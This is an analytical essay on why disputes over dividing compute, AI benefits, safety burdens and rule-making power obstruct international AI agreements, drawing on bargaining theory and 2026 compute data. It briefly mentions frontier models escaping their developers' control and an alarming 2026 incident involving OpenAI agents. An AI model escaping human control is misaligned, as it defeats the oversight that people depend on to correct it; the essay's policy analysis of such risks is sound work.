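# Disputes over fair shares as an obstacle to international AI agreements

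## What an AI agreement would have to divide

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of commitments among states, and perhaps companies, about how they build and use AI. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Supporters of an agreement fear that such models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape their developers' control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm as AI grows more capable (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A model that one country builds can do damage in any other, so no government can deal with the danger alone.

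States can accept all of this and still fail to agree on terms. A deal has to settle who may hold how much computing power, who receives the gains from AI, who bears the cost of making it safe, and who writes the rules. On each point, states and companies make claims about fairness that cannot all be met.

### The four things in dispute

**Compute** means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and the amount of calculation they can do. The supply at any given time is limited, partly because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American rules on selling China the H200, a powerful chip from the US company Nvidia, rest on the assumption that a chip for one country can mean one fewer for the other. An exporter has to show that its sales to China will not reduce the capacity available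 to customers in the United States, a condition that the research group Epoch AI set out to test in *Data on AI chip components* (2026).

The **benefits** of AI include revenue, taxes, jobs and the use of the systems themselves. Their total need not be fixed, and a good agreement might enlarge it, because a hundred countries can use the same trained model. But running a model takes chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) supports a proposal for an "AI Gavi", named after the alliance that finances vaccines for children in poor countries. If a cloud company gave such a body a thousand hours of chip time for a health ministry in Malawi, it could not sell those hours to a bank in London. Such a donation would be the simplest form of benefit sharing, which means giving others resources, access to AI systems or a part of the profits.

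A **safety burden** is whatever a state or company gives up for safety, such as speed, money spent on testing, privacy from outside inspectors, or a military advantage. Suppose OpenAI holds back a new model for three months so that outsiders can test it, while Google releases a similar model on schedule. Some of OpenAI's customers will move to Google. If the testing prevents an accident, people everywhere are safer, including Google's customers, but only OpenAI has carried the burden. Every party therefore has a reason to want strict testing but to let someone else go first.

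The last thing to divide is **a say over the rules**. In January 2025 the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy American AI chips freely, adversaries could buy almost none, and most other countries faced licences and a cap on the compute each could import. The US government withdrew the rule in May 2025 and began bargaining with countries individually. The capped countries had no vote on either decision. Control over rules is so hard to share because a veto for one party limits everyone who could previously act alone, as a vote for these countries would have limited the US government.

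### Who holds the compute

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure, though the result depends heavily on what one counts. The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection that includes a data release of 27 October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

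The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported from the same release in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's chips but a smaller share of total computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

Researchers at the University of Oxford instead counted "cloud regions", which are clusters of connected data centres whose capacity anyone can rent. They covered nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. Of 225 such regions, 132 had AI chips, and these were in just 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The method records whether a type of chip is available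 at a location but not how many there are, as *The geography of AI compute*, an article on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), acknowledges. A small site in Europe therefore counts as much as a giant one in Virginia.

| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips received since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
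| Performance of known AI chip clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips (Oxford count) | 26 of 132 (20%) | 22 of 132 (17%) | 84 of 132 (64%) |

The two leading states, the United States and China, look nearly equal by the Oxford count, but the American share of computing power is about seven times the Chinese share. Computing power is clearly the better guide to who can train a frontier model, since training depends on how much calculation a developer can bring together. The Oxford figures are more useful for showing whether a country has any AI capacity available to rent within its borders.

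Smuggling makes it harder to estimate how much AI computing power China has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a very wide range for a figure that a treaty might one day use.

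Location is also a poor guide to control. The Decoder reported in *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* that American companies run 87 of the Oxford study's AI hubs, although only 26 are on American territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that a country does not necessarily control a data centre on its territory if a foreign firm operates it. Territory still matters, because a government can inspect or regulate what is inside its borders. But the effect of a limit on "Brazil's compute" would depend on whether it covered every chip in Brazil or only the chips that Brazilians own.

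### The parties

The United States and China lead in AI, and only they could in principle build a complete AI industry without depending on other countries. The United States is ahead at almost every stage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic.

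Middle powers have money, skilled people and some bargaining power, but they can't make all the technology AI requires on their own. They include the members of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the Gulf states. Their position is weaker than their wealth might suggest. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single American site, the cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. But a few middle powers control something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

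Developing countries are the most numerous group, and most of them produce no compute. They also face more basic problems, such as unreliable electricity and expensive capital. Ereli, drawing on a report by the United Nations Development Programme, puts AI use in many low-income countries at around 5% of the population, against two-thirds or more in high-income ones. India counts as a developing country by average income but not by computing budget, and China also describes itself as a developing country.

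The companies are parties in their own right, because they own most of what an agreement would limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the strongest models but run them largely on other companies' machines. The main Chinese companies are Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. France and Canada value smaller domestic developers, such as Mistral AI and Cohere respectively, as a way to avoid depending entirely on American or Chinese companies.

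### What states have already signed

There were many international texts on AI by December 2026, but none of those described here gives any country an allowance of compute or divides binding safety burdens among the states that lead in AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier models could cause serious harm. The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, and companies made voluntary Frontier Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can bind a state. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purpose is cooperation rather than limits. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 comes closest to hard law among states,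 and requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act places binding safety duties on developers of the largest models who sell there, but it is EU legislation, not an agreement with the United States or China. Ereli argues that the summits and the G7 process have barely addressed who can produce AI.

The newest addition is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which French President Emmanuel Macron convened. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Lists from the first day differ slightly. The Turkish news agency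 Anadolu Ajansı, in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, named six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also reported that the declaration remains open to new signers, which may explain the difference. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

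The signers promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also undertook to build in ways of shutting their models down and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves much to their own judgment. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth. On shares, that is hard to dispute, because the text contains no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no figures for anybody's compute. The absence of two states is at least as important, since by Epoch's figures they have received more than four-fifths of the AI compute delivered since 2022.

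### Disputes over shares and disputes over principles

Two parties arguing about a fair division may disagree about the size of a share or about the principle for setting it. These disagreements have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

An allocation rule is a formula for dividing limits, duties or gains among the parties. One such rule, historical shares, sets each party's limit in proportion to what it already holds. Even if the United States and China both accepted this rule, they could still disagree about how large each share should be. China would prefer to count chips, which gives it 18%, and the United States would prefer to count computing power, which gives China 10%. Smuggled chips would be especially awkward, since China could claim credit for them only by admitting that it had them. Evidence could narrow the disagreement. Inspectors can visit data centres, and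 the parties can agree on a unit or, failing that, on a share between the two figures.

Governments can accept the same numbers and still disagree about the principle for dividing shares. Suppose another government rejects historical shares, arguing that they reward whoever arrived first, and demands an equal allowance for every person on Earth. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%, so dividing shares by population instead of existing holdings would cut the American share from 72% to about 4%. By comparison, changing the unit from computing power to chips moves China's share by eight percentage points. Inspections could establish what countries have, but they could not settle a disagreement about what countries are entitled to.

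Some questions about measurement also affect how shares are divided. The choice between counting chips by territory and by owner, for example, decides whether an American company's data centre in Brazil uses up Brazil's allowance or America's. Each side is likely to find reasons of principle for the method that suits it.

Parties can also agree on a principle without settling the shares. The Paris Call's signers affirmed that everyone in the AI industry bears responsibility "based on their role in this ecosystem". Few could object to this, since it assigns no one a particular amount. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, set definite caps for individual countries without basing them on a principle those countries had accepted.

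On compute, negotiators could only briefly avoid the argument over principle by settling on a set of numbers. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's stock grew at that pace, a ceiling fixed at its level on the day of signing would be less than a third of what the country would otherwise have held a year later. The parties would have to renegotiate the figures almost at once or agree on a rule for adjusting them.

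## How a dispute over shares can block a deal that benefits both sides

Two governments that favor different rules for dividing compute may fail to reach an agreement even when both prefer either rule to no agreement. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating, offers several explanations for this.

### One deal, three fair divisions

Imagine two states, a leader in AI and a follower. Everything they value, such as revenue, safety and military security, is measured in a single unit. If they race, the leader gets 6 units a year and the follower gets 2. Bargaining theorists call these no-deal outcomes the disagreement point. The states could instead agree on pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Pacing would prevent accidents and wasted effort, raising their combined total from 8 units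 a year to 16. They can divide the 16 however they like, for example by adjusting limits on chips or by making payments.

The leader would gain from any share above 6 and the follower from any share above 2. The bargaining range, the set of deals that both prefer to no deal, therefore includes every division that gives the leader between 6 and 14. At least three divisions in this range could reasonably be called fair.

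| Division | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 6 | 2 |
| Equal split of the gain | 10 | 6 |
| Equal totals | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to no-deal strength | 12 | 4 |

A supporter of the equal split would say that the 6 and the 2 already belong to the two states, so only the additional 8 units are open to division. Equal totals appeal to anyone who thinks the leader's head start was luck, or that the two states matter equally because the deal needs both signatures. Division in proportion to no-deal strength, which closely resembles division by historical shares, leaves the leader three times as well off as the follower, just as it would be without a deal.

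If the leader insists on 12 and the follower on 8, their claims add up to 20, but the deal yields only 16. Unless one of them gives way, the talks fail, the states go back to 6 and 2, and together they lose 8 units a year. Each would have done better by accepting the other's rule, since the leader would have had 8 rather than 6 under equal totals, and the follower 4 rather than 2 under proportional division.

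### Two theories of a reasonable bargain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a situation like this if they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. His answer was the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the no-deal outcome. If the leader gets *x* and the follower gets *y*, the product is

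(*x* − 6) × (*y* − 2), where *x* + *y* = 16.

Shares of 10 and 6 give each state a gain of 4, and the product of the gains is 16, the highest that any division gives. Shares of 12 and 4 give a product of 6 × 2 = 12, and shares of 8 and 8 give 2 × 6 = 12.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash derived the formula from conditions, or axioms, that he thought any sensible solution should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four of them:

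- The parties waste nothing, so no other deal would be better for one without being worse for the other. Economists call this Pareto optimality.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The scale for measuring a party's satisfaction doesn't matter. Doubling all of the follower's numbers would leave the actual deal unchanged.
- If some deals become impossible but the chosen deal remains possible, the parties still choose it.

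Nash proved that only his formula satisfies all four conditions. The condition about scale is especially useful in bargaining between states, because nobody knows how to compare a unit of satisfaction in the United States with one in China. In the example, Nash's solution matches the equal split of the gain only because the states can transfer units one for one.

The last axiom is the most controversial. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself later expressed misgivings about it. Other critics objected that if the deals that become impossible all favoured the same party, the result should perhaps shift against that party. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the disputed axiom with the condition that a party should not end up worse off if more deals become possible and the best result the other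 side could hope for stays the same. Nash's formula can violate this condition. They showed that the new set of four axioms also leads to exactly one solution.

Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the original example both states could hope to gain at most 8, so the result is again 10 and 6. Now suppose the follower's electricity grid is so weak that the follower can gain at most 4 from any deal. Nash's solution is still 10 and 6, because that deal remains possible and nobody would have chosen the deals that were lost. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes, because losing those deals lowers the follower's largest possible gain to 4 while the leader's is still 8. The leader should therefore gain twice as much as the follower. Each state gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain, which leaves the leader with about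 11.3 and the follower with about 4.7.

The leader could therefore cite one respected theorem to support 11.3, and the follower could cite another to support 6, without either making a mathematical error. To choose between the theorems, they would have to decide as a matter of principle whether a party should get a smaller share because it can no longer hope for as much.

Nash's solution may also not be fair in the ordinary sense, although he used the phrase "fair bargain". Suppose the leader stops selling chips to the follower, and the follower's no-deal outcome falls from 2 to 0. Nash's formula now gives the leader 11 and the follower 5, so the leader has gained a unit by making the follower's position worse. Nash excluded such cases by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, but states with export controls can do so. Kıbrıs distinguishes between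 reading a bargaining solution as a prediction and as a recommendation. In this example, Nash's formula is more convincing as a prediction.

### Power and the choice among good deals

The divisions that add up to 16 form what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that waste nothing. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Krasner argued that disputes over international communications were mainly about which point on this frontier to choose. He found that states often agreed that cooperation was worthwhile but fought over its terms, and that their relative power explained the results. Many scholars at the time thought instead that states failed to cooperate because they lacked information or feared cheating.

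In his cases of cross-border broadcasting and satellite photography of other countries, some states could act without anyone else's cooperation. Power was unequal, states shared no basic principles, and they created no common rules. Radio frequencies required cooperation, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other and even a powerful state cannot solve the problem alone. States made rules for frequencies and changed them as the balance of power changed.

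AI raises issues of both kinds. The United States can restrict exports of American chips on its own, but it can't stop every Chinese company from building a dangerous model. If Krasner's pattern holds, weaker states will find it easier to get joint rules on dangers they could cause themselves than on resources the leading state already controls.

Power alone doesn't explain why talks collapse, however, because two sides that know who is stronger can write a deal that reflects it and avoid the losses from a quarrel. In Nash's bargaining model, the two sides always reach agreement, so explaining failure requires dropping at least one of its assumptions.

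### Hidden information

Governments know less about each other's preferences than Nash's bargainers do. Suppose the leader is unsure whether the follower would get 2 or 6 without a deal. It thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the follower is weak and would get only 2. The leader can make one final offer.

If the leader offers slightly more than 6, both weak and strong followers will accept, and the leader will keep almost 10. If it offers slightly more than 2, a weak follower will accept, leaving the leader with almost 14, but a strong follower will refuse, leaving the leader with 6. On average, the low offer brings the leader about 12 (three-quarters of 14 plus a quarter of 6), which is better than 10. A rational leader will therefore make the low offer and accept a one-in-four chance of failure. If the follower is strong, the two states end up with a total of 12 units, 4 fewer than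 a deal would have given them.

The follower could announce that it is strong, but a weak follower would make the same announcement. Agreeing in advance to use Nash's formula would not remove the temptation to exaggerate. If the follower persuades everyone that its no-deal outcome is 6, the formula will give each side 8, instead of 10 for the leader and 6 for the follower. If the leader responds by claiming that it could get 11 on its own, the two stated outcomes add up to 17, more than the 16 available from a deal, so no deal appears possible.

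States can also gain from hiding their fear that talks will fail. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country seeking to join it negotiate the tariff the country may charge on imports from the EU. The country wants a high tariff. If neither side minds risk, Nash's formula sets the tariff halfway between the two extremes. If only the country dislikes risk, the tariff falls to a third of the way up from the lower extreme. Each side therefore has a reason to seem less worried about failure than it is.

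Both problems would be severe in talks about AI. What China would get without a deal depends partly on its companies' unreleased models and on smuggled chips, which outsiders can count only very roughly. Inspections would help, but a state would normally admit inspectors as part of an agreement, and negotiators need the information to reach one.

A state can also prove its strength by waiting. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that a state that loses little from having no deal can hold out longer than one that loses a lot. Refusing to settle is therefore more convincing than just saying it is strong. But while it waits, neither state gets the benefits of a deal.

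### Holding out for the better deal

States may hold out even if they have no secrets. Fearon pointed out that states usually have to choose among several possible agreements and then enforce the one they chose. Earlier scholars had concentrated on enforcement, arguing that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. Fearon accepted this but added that a long future also makes the choice of agreement more important, which gives each side a reason to wait for the other to give in.

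His model allows only two possible deals. In the 16-unit example, these could be 12 units for the leader and 4 for the follower, which the leader prefers, or 8 units each, which the follower prefers. Either state can end the dispute at any time by accepting the other's preferred deal.

The leader loses 2 units for every year it waits, because it stays at 6 instead of accepting 8. If the follower gives in, the leader will get 12 instead of 8, an extra 4 units a year for as long as the deal lasts. If the deal is permanent and the leader discounts future benefits by 10% a year, that gain is worth 40 units today. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the follower will give in during that year is at least 2 in 40, or 5%. The same calculation applies to the follower, which also loses 2 units a year by waiting and would gain 4 a year by winning.

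In Fearon's equilibrium, each state concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. In this example, that rate is about 5% a year for each state, so the average dispute lasts ten years if neither concedes at the very start. Over those ten years, the two states lose a total of 80 units. If they care more about the future and discount it by only 5%, the prize doubles in value and the average wait rises to 20 years.

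The effect depends on how long the parties expect the deal to last. If its benefits will be available for only one year, a party that holds out for that year loses all of them. If they will be available for 20 years, a party gives up 2 units by waiting a year, and if it wins, it gains an extra 4 in each of the remaining 19 years. A fixed ceiling on compute would soon need renegotiation, so a party would gain fairly little by winning any single set of figures. A rule that adjusted the ceilings automatically would avoid these repeated talks, but it might last for decades, and by Fearon's argument the parties would fight much harder over it.

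Fear of AI could shorten the dispute. Suppose both states come to believe that racing is more dangerous than they thought, and each lowers its estimate of its no-deal outcome by 4 units, to 2 for the leader and −2 for the follower. Each state now loses 6 units for each year of waiting instead of 2, and the average dispute falls from ten years to a little over three. Nash's division would remain 10 and 6, because both estimates fell by the same amount. If only one state became more afraid, it would be under more pressure to concede.

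Fearon gives two examples from world trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions only in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. In Fearon's view, these governments bargained so hard over the terms because they expected the final agreement to be binding.

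Fearon's other example is the early nuclear arms race. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called the resulting US bargaining power "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as a decision to wait for the Soviet Union to give in. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had offered the simpler explanation that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. If that is right, there was no bargaining range, and so no mutually beneficial deal to lose. The memo fits Fearon's account better, because Dulles treats delay as a way to get better terms later, but one official's memo is not enough to establish what a whole government wanted.

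There are also theoretical reasons for caution. States can usually propose more than two deals. Standard models predict immediate agreement when states know each other's preferences and can offer any compromise. When states don't know each other's preferences, the models' predictions conflict. Even with only two deals, states may agree quickly if the difference between the deals is small. Fearon calculates that if the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and states discount the future by 10% a year, they will agree within a year about 63% of the time. The stakes are much higher in the 16-unit example, because the leader gains three times as much from 12 as from 8.

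Having many parties can also help, because the others may go ahead without one that holds out. When Britain delayed talks on the European single market in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten to create a free trade area by themselves. A similar threat might work against a middle power in AI talks. It would be much weaker against the United States or China, because those are the two states a compute agreement would most need to limit.

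Fearon also warns of a selection effect in the historical record. States that expect everyone to cheat put little effort into negotiating terms, so the serious negotiations scholars observe are mostly ones in which enforcement looked possible. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American arms control proposals were not very serious. Satellites later made it possible to count missiles from space, and the two sides then argued at length about which missiles to count and how many each could have. A study of only these later talks would overstate the importance of disputes over shares across the whole period. Similarly, the fact that states have not agreed on compute allowances does not prove that disputes over shares are the obstacle. States may not have begun to argue about shares because they doubt that anyone could check compliance.

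### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

A deal can also fail because one party expects the other to become more powerful and demand new terms. Suppose the follower is catching up and, once it has, will be able to hold the leader to 3 units a year. The leader can prevent this by refusing a deal and blocking the follower's access to chips, which keeps the outcome at 6 and 2.

Over ten years, blocking brings the leader 60 units. If it signs a deal instead, and the follower catches up after the first year, the leader can expect 3 units in each of the nine remaining years, or 27 in total. Even if the follower let it keep all 16 units in the first year, the leader would have only 43, so it will refuse the deal.

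Under a better arrangement, the follower would promise to leave the leader 10 units every year. After ten years, the leader would have 100 units and the follower would have 60 instead of 20. The follower might make this promise sincerely, but after the first year it would be strong enough to break it and would gain by doing so. The leader can foresee this, so it has little reason to rely on the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. More generous terms in the first year can't solve it, because the leader would still lack protection later. A solution would have to limit how fast the balance of power changes or penalize the follower heavily for breaking its promise.

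A deal can also fail because it would change the balance of power. The parties may then care about relative gains, which are their gains measured against a rival's. A leader that would otherwise accept 4 more units may refuse them if the follower will also get 4 and could spend them on weapons. Fearon argues that this too is a commitment problem, because the leader would have nothing to fear if the follower could bind itself not to use its new strength.

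Concern about relative gains narrows the bargaining range. Suppose each state counts every unit its rival receives as a loss of half a unit to itself. The leader will then refuse any share below about 8.7, up from 6, and the follower will refuse to let the leader have more than about 11.3, down from 14. This rules out equal totals and proportional division, the two rules the states were arguing over, but still allows an equal split of the gain. If each state counted every unit its rival receives as a loss of a full unit, the only division both would accept is 10 for the leader and 6 for the follower, and neither would consider itself better off for signing.

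Fearon adds a condition that people often overlook, which is that relative gains should block a deal only if the states cannot find a division that preserves the balance of power. In the example, if the difference in power matters, a division that leaves them with 10 and 6 preserves the balance because the leader remains 4 units ahead. If the ratio matters, only 12 and 4 preserves it, at three to one. It is hard to see why relative gains would lead the states to reject every balanced division unless they are quarrelling over terms, or are cautious and cannot predict who will gain more.

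He was also sceptical of the evidence. Studies of trade talks among the United States, Europe and Japan had shown each side fighting for the larger share, but hardly showed that governments feared the others would use their shares for military threats or economic extortion. That fear is more plausible between the United States and China, since both expect AI to have military uses.

### When each side believes in its own rule

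None of these four explanations requires anyone to believe that a division is unfair. A government with no views on fairness could hide what it would accept, hold out for better terms, distrust a rising rival's promises or worry about a rival's gains. It might talk about fairness in public, but the bargaining would be much the same if it didn't.

Sincere beliefs about fairness can prevent a deal even if both sides have full information, the balance of power is stable and any agreement would be enforceable. In *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, Birkeland and Tungodden (2014) modelled two people who care about both money and dividing it fairly. If both care strongly about fairness but disagree about what it requires, they may fail to reach a deal.

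The 16-unit example can illustrate a simplified version of this idea. Suppose each state counts its material gain, then subtracts a penalty for every unit by which its share falls short of what it considers fair. The leader believes it should have 12 units and the follower believes it should have 8. If they split the units 10 and 6, each gains 4 but is 2 short of what it considers fair. If a unit of shortfall counts as much as a unit of gain, each state values the deal at 4 − 2 = 2, and both will sign. If it counts three times as much, each values the deal at 4 − 6 = −2, and both will refuse. Giving one state a larger share only makes the deal less acceptable to the other. Some compromise exists if a unit of shortfall counts less than twice as much as a unit of gain, but none exists if it counts more than that.

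In this case the deal benefits both sides only in material terms, and by their own standards the states are right to refuse it. Neither a deadline nor more information about each other's finances would help them agree. To reach a deal, one of them would have to change its mind about fairness or care less about it. Laboratory experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair whatever rule favours oneself, suggest that this would be difficult.

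Belief in fairness can also make agreement easier. If both states had a no-deal outcome of 4, all three rules (equal gains, equal totals and proportional division) would give each state 8. States that both wanted to be fair would then choose the same deal and might avoid a long contest. The three rules give different divisions only because the leader has a higher no-deal outcome than the follower.

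Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using software agents that learn by trial and error. They wanted to know what would happen if, for example, two companies separately trained AI systems to negotiate for them. In one of their games, two players choose option B or option S in each round. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

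Both players would rather match than not, but there is a case for either option. B has the higher total, 5 points against 4, while S is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin that both can see would give the players 3 and 1.5 points on average. This is Nash's solution because it gives the highest product of the two players' points. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles "normative disagreement".

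They trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to give weight to equality, then paired agents that had not trained together. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs usually still cooperated. In games like the one with B and S, performance fell slightly when the two agents had learned the same principle and sharply when they had learned different ones. No agent was selfish in the usual sense, and each would have cooperated well with a copy of itself.

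In a second game, where agents move around a grid and collect coins, some agents mistook a partner's attempt to follow a different principle of fairness for cheating and punished it. Governments could make the same mistake. If the follower builds more data centres because it believes it is entitled to an equal total, the leader may see this as a violation and retaliate, even though the follower thinks it is keeping to the spirit of the deal.

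To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. An agent first checks whether its partner is following a different principle. If so, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real defection. In the game with B and S, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no principles in common.

The drawback is that an agent that accepts either principle will end up following its partner's favourite whenever the partner accepts only that one. In the 16-unit example, a leader willing to consider both 12 and 8 would get 8 if the follower refused to discuss anything else. This gives both sides a reason to appear rigid, and if both do, they fail to agree. The experiments used simple games with two players who knew each other's payoffs, so they show that fairness rules alone can cause failure, but not how often this happens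 between governments.

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that choosing a principle is itself a bargaining problem, because the choice favours one side over the other. Choosing a method for making that choice raises the same problem, so the parties can't avoid it by agreeing on a method first. Torges is more hopeful about agreeing early, because AI developers today are unsure which principles would favour them later but can be fairly sure that they would lose from a serious conflict. That should make it easier for them to accept a common rule now than after the results are known.

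Nobody yet knows who will profit most from future AI systems, so states may find it easier to agree on a rule for sharing those profits than on one for dividing the data centres they already have. Every government can work out roughly what it would lose under a given formula for dividing existing chips, so it is probably too late to agree on one before knowing whom it favours.

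## The case for letting the leading states keep their advantage

If an agreement limited each state's compute in proportion to what it already holds, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. Many people in the US government and the American AI industry want to preserve that lead, with or without an agreement. They argue that American companies earned it, that the world is safer when democracies hold it, and that no state signs away an advantage it can keep. Someone can accept one of these arguments without the others, and they don't all support the same kind of deal.

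### Three arguments for staying ahead

American companies bought their chips at market prices, with money from willing customers and investors, before anyone knew whether the spending would pay off. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or got from its owner by free exchange, however unequal the result. On this view, a treaty that divided compute by population would transfer it from those who bore the risk to those who didn't. It could also discourage companies from building the next generation of data centres.

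Export controls weaken this argument. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a supporter of the controls, called them a major contributor to the American lead. Chinese companies had the money to buy more of the best chips, but the US government stopped Nvidia from selling them. Nozick's principle protects what Americans obtained by free exchange, but not obviously the part of the gap that exists because a government blocked other people's exchanges.

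Amodei argues instead that a democratic lead is safer. He thinks that within a year or two AI may amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of them working at once on weapons, intelligence and science. A nation only three years behind could then be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Because AI could also make repression permanent, he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

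In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument vague. One country might have the best models while another leads in robotics or manufacturing, and a better model does not produce a better army without factories, minerals and trained people. Bauschard also argues that Amodei is inconsistent, because he warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that AI will obey whichever state builds it.

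If nobody can control the most advanced systems, it matters less who builds them first. A defender of the lead could answer that a state with time to spare can test its systems, while a state struggling to catch up will cut corners. That is plausible, but it depends on the leader being careful, and the incident that did most to alarm Amodei in 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, an American company.

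The claim that no state signs away an advantage it can keep is a prediction, and it would hold even if the advantage were undeserved. In the 16-unit example, the leader will refuse any share below 6, even if that share is fair. But it would accept 12, which is twice what it gets by racing and three times what the follower gets. The prediction therefore counts only against deals that would erase the lead. It also applies only to an advantage the state can keep, so a leader that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to negotiate early, while it can still get good terms.

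### No limits, or limits with chip controls

The Trump administration opposes international limits on AI in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later, President Trump also objected when the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development. The administration has long favoured light regulation in the hope that American AI will surpass China's, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). One commentator, Leavy (2026), took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

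Leading states can keep their advantage and still cooperate in some ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline takes no compute from either side and slows neither down, so the leader can agree to it without giving up any of its lead.

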